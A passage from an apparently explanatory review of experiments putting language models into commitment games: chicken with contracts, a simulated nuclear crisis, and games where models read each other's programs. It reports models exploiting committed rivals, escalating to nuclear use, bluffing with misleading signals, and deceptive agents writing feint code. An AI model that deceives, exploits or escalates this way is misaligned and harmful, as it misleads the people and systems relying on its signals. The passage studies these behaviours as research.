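The mediator helped most, raising the share of best joint outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points. Contracts raised it by only 3 points, partly because they backfired in chicken, which makes up a quarter of the stories. The researchers chose the promised action to produce a good joint outcome, which in chicken usually meant swerving, but crashes rose from 6 per cent of cases to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages.

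Game theory predicts that a player will dare if it is sure that its rival will swerve, and the models often did. They crashed because each side had heard that the other would swerve, but the experiment did not require either side to do so. If both contracts had been binding, both players would have had to swerve and neither would have crashed. The 38 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of the danger of contracts, but good evidence that these models will take advantage of a rival that has committed to swerving.

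The models responded to commitments less consistently than the theory predicts. In most cases without a crash, at least one side swerved even though it had read that the other side was bound to swerve. The models also gave a lot of weight to non-binding messages. Crashes rose by 20 points after a statement of intent alone, compared with 32 points after a contract backed by independent monitoring and financial penalties. A rival might therefore be able to influence such a model by announcing a commitment without making one.

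The experiment doesn't show how the models respond to the opposite commitment, in which a rival has bound itself to dare. Such a commitment is what would make a threat work, and a model that avoids crashes as reliably as GPT-5.2 might give way to it. But the high rates of mutual swerving can't confirm this, because a model that swerves when it expects its rival to swerve too isn't yielding to a threat.

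Cobben and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark, *CoopEval* by Tewolde and colleagues, that tests contracts between models using abstract payoffs instead of stories. It compares contracts to repetition, reputation and mediation in four social dilemmas. Its purpose is to find ways to sustain cooperation, so it too is mainly about commitment as a remedy.

### Threats in a nuclear crisis

Two of the models that often swerved in chicken behaved very differently in a longer conflict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

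On every turn, each model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It forecast the opponent's next action.
3. It chose a public signal of what it intended to do and a private action, which didn't have to match.

Both models chose at the same time from 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear exchange. The models received descriptions of these actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Occasionally an accident replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told.

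At least one side made nuclear threats or took similar steps in every game, and both sides did so in 95 per cent of them. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Of the three all-out nuclear attacks, Gemini chose one deliberately, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two happened when accidents made GPT-5.2's already extreme choices worse.

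The ladder included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating action taken was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. When models backed down, they reduced the violence without giving the opponent anything. Payne reports that threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance, and that conflicts sped up when each side found the other highly credible.

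GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both swerved in at least 95 per cent of their chicken stories, so the setting must matter a great deal. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The rules may also have contributed, because every game produced a winner and a loser, whereas in chicken, both players do fairly well if they both swerve. A crisis also lets a model escalate a little at a time, without facing a single choice between yielding and disaster.

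### Reputations that misled

In the crisis games, models could judge each other's commitments only by words and past behaviour. On average, the models did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time, but Gemini did so only 50 per cent of the time.

Claude was more selective about keeping to its signals. When little was at stake, its actions matched them 84 per cent of the time, which built trust, but at higher levels of conflict it usually went further than it had announced. This fits Leskelä's warning about agents that are honest only in small matters, whether or not Claude planned this from the start.

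GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem in games without a deadline. It reliably signalled restraint and its opponents believed it, so they could escalate safely. It lost all four of those games against other models. Similarly, in the contract experiment, a believable promise to swerve encouraged the other side to dare.

When the scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games against other models, and its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to just beyond threatening a strategic strike. In one game against Gemini, it announced a sharp escalation on turn 18 but held back. On turn 19 it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had forecast a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 had often done less than it announced.

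The earlier bluffs made a real attack harder to foresee. They also show that behaviour alone is a weak basis for judging a commitment, since the 18 turns Gemini had observed misled it about the turn that decided the game. A rival that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have formed the same wrong impression.

There were too few games to give precise rates, and the scenarios varied along with the deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. All three models now have successors. The main limitation is that nothing bound a model to do what it signaled, so the games provide evidence about bluffing and reputation, but not about whether a threat works better when the opponent can verify it. Payne cites survey experiments with human respondents by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which suggest that nuclear threats may be more credible when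 an automated system backs them, because people then have less control.

### Models that read each other's programs

A program that a rival can read is a real commitment for as long as it runs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) examines how well language models use such programs. "Open-source game" is another name for a program game.

The researchers first tested whether models understand program code. They collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Given a program's code, a model had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing strategy names, and 84 per cent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Models made more mistakes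 with programs that act partly at random.

Whether that is accurate enough for chicken depends on how bad a crash would be. Suppose a model reads a rival's program, concludes that it will swerve, and is wrong 12 per cent of the time. That is below the threshold of 1/6, or about 17 per cent, so the model should dare. If a crash is worth −97 instead of −9, the threshold is 2 per cent. The model should then swerve even if the code appears to swerve too, so reading it hasn't helped. (The error rate is borrowed from a different game, and models may misread aggressive and peaceful programs at different rates.)

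In the main experiment, the agents were copies of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds against each other. Before writing its next program, each agent could study its opponent's last one and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times. They gave the agents one of three instructions: to maximise their own score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped.

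The agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for a coin of its own colour and loses 2 points when its opponent takes a coin of that colour. Both therefore do best if each leaves the other's coins alone, but either can gain by taking every coin.

All three kinds of agent scored highest against cooperative opponents. The selfish and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences into their programs. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints, meaning code designed mainly to mislead its reader. GPT-4o made these classifications, so their reliability depends on how accurately it read the programs.

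The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, when they relied more on how the opponent had played. In the prisoner's dilemma, many agents settled on versions of tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Two powerful AIs can't use this strategy in a single game of chicken, because there is no previous move to copy.

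Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to calculate which kinds of agent would spread if successful ones multiplied. In the Coin Game, the purely selfish agents took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on its starting mixture.

Both cooperation and exploitation occurred when agents could read each other's programs, but the experiment can't show that this access increased either, because it included no matches between agents without it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier study, by Hutter (2020), in which agents that learned by trial and error failed to cooperate even though they were transparent to each other.

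*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* gives a more favourable example, but in games where the players share their rewards, so neither could gain by threatening the other. Each agent used o4-mini to write a program in response to the other's code, then revised it using the score and any error messages. In one game, both players get 11 if they choose the first of three actions, but both lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. A player that can't predict its partner has good reason to avoid the first action. The agents quickly settled on that action and got 11 each. They were much less reliable in a game that required them to move around a grid and collect food together.

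Neither experiment tested proof of a utility function. The researchers ran the submitted programs, so the program an agent read was the one its opponent used. Agents could inspect each other's code and past play, but not the instructions behind them. An agent could read a deceptive opponent's latest program without learning that the opponent had been told to deceive, and the opponent could write a different program at the next stage.

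A direct test of the threat in chicken would need a model whose goals had really changed. Researchers could train one model never to swerve, leave another unchanged, and let a third model audit whichever one it faces before choosing an action. The experiment would show whether the third model swerves once it thinks the chance of facing a committed opponent is above 1/6, and whether an owner who only pretended to have retrained its model could also make the third model swerve.
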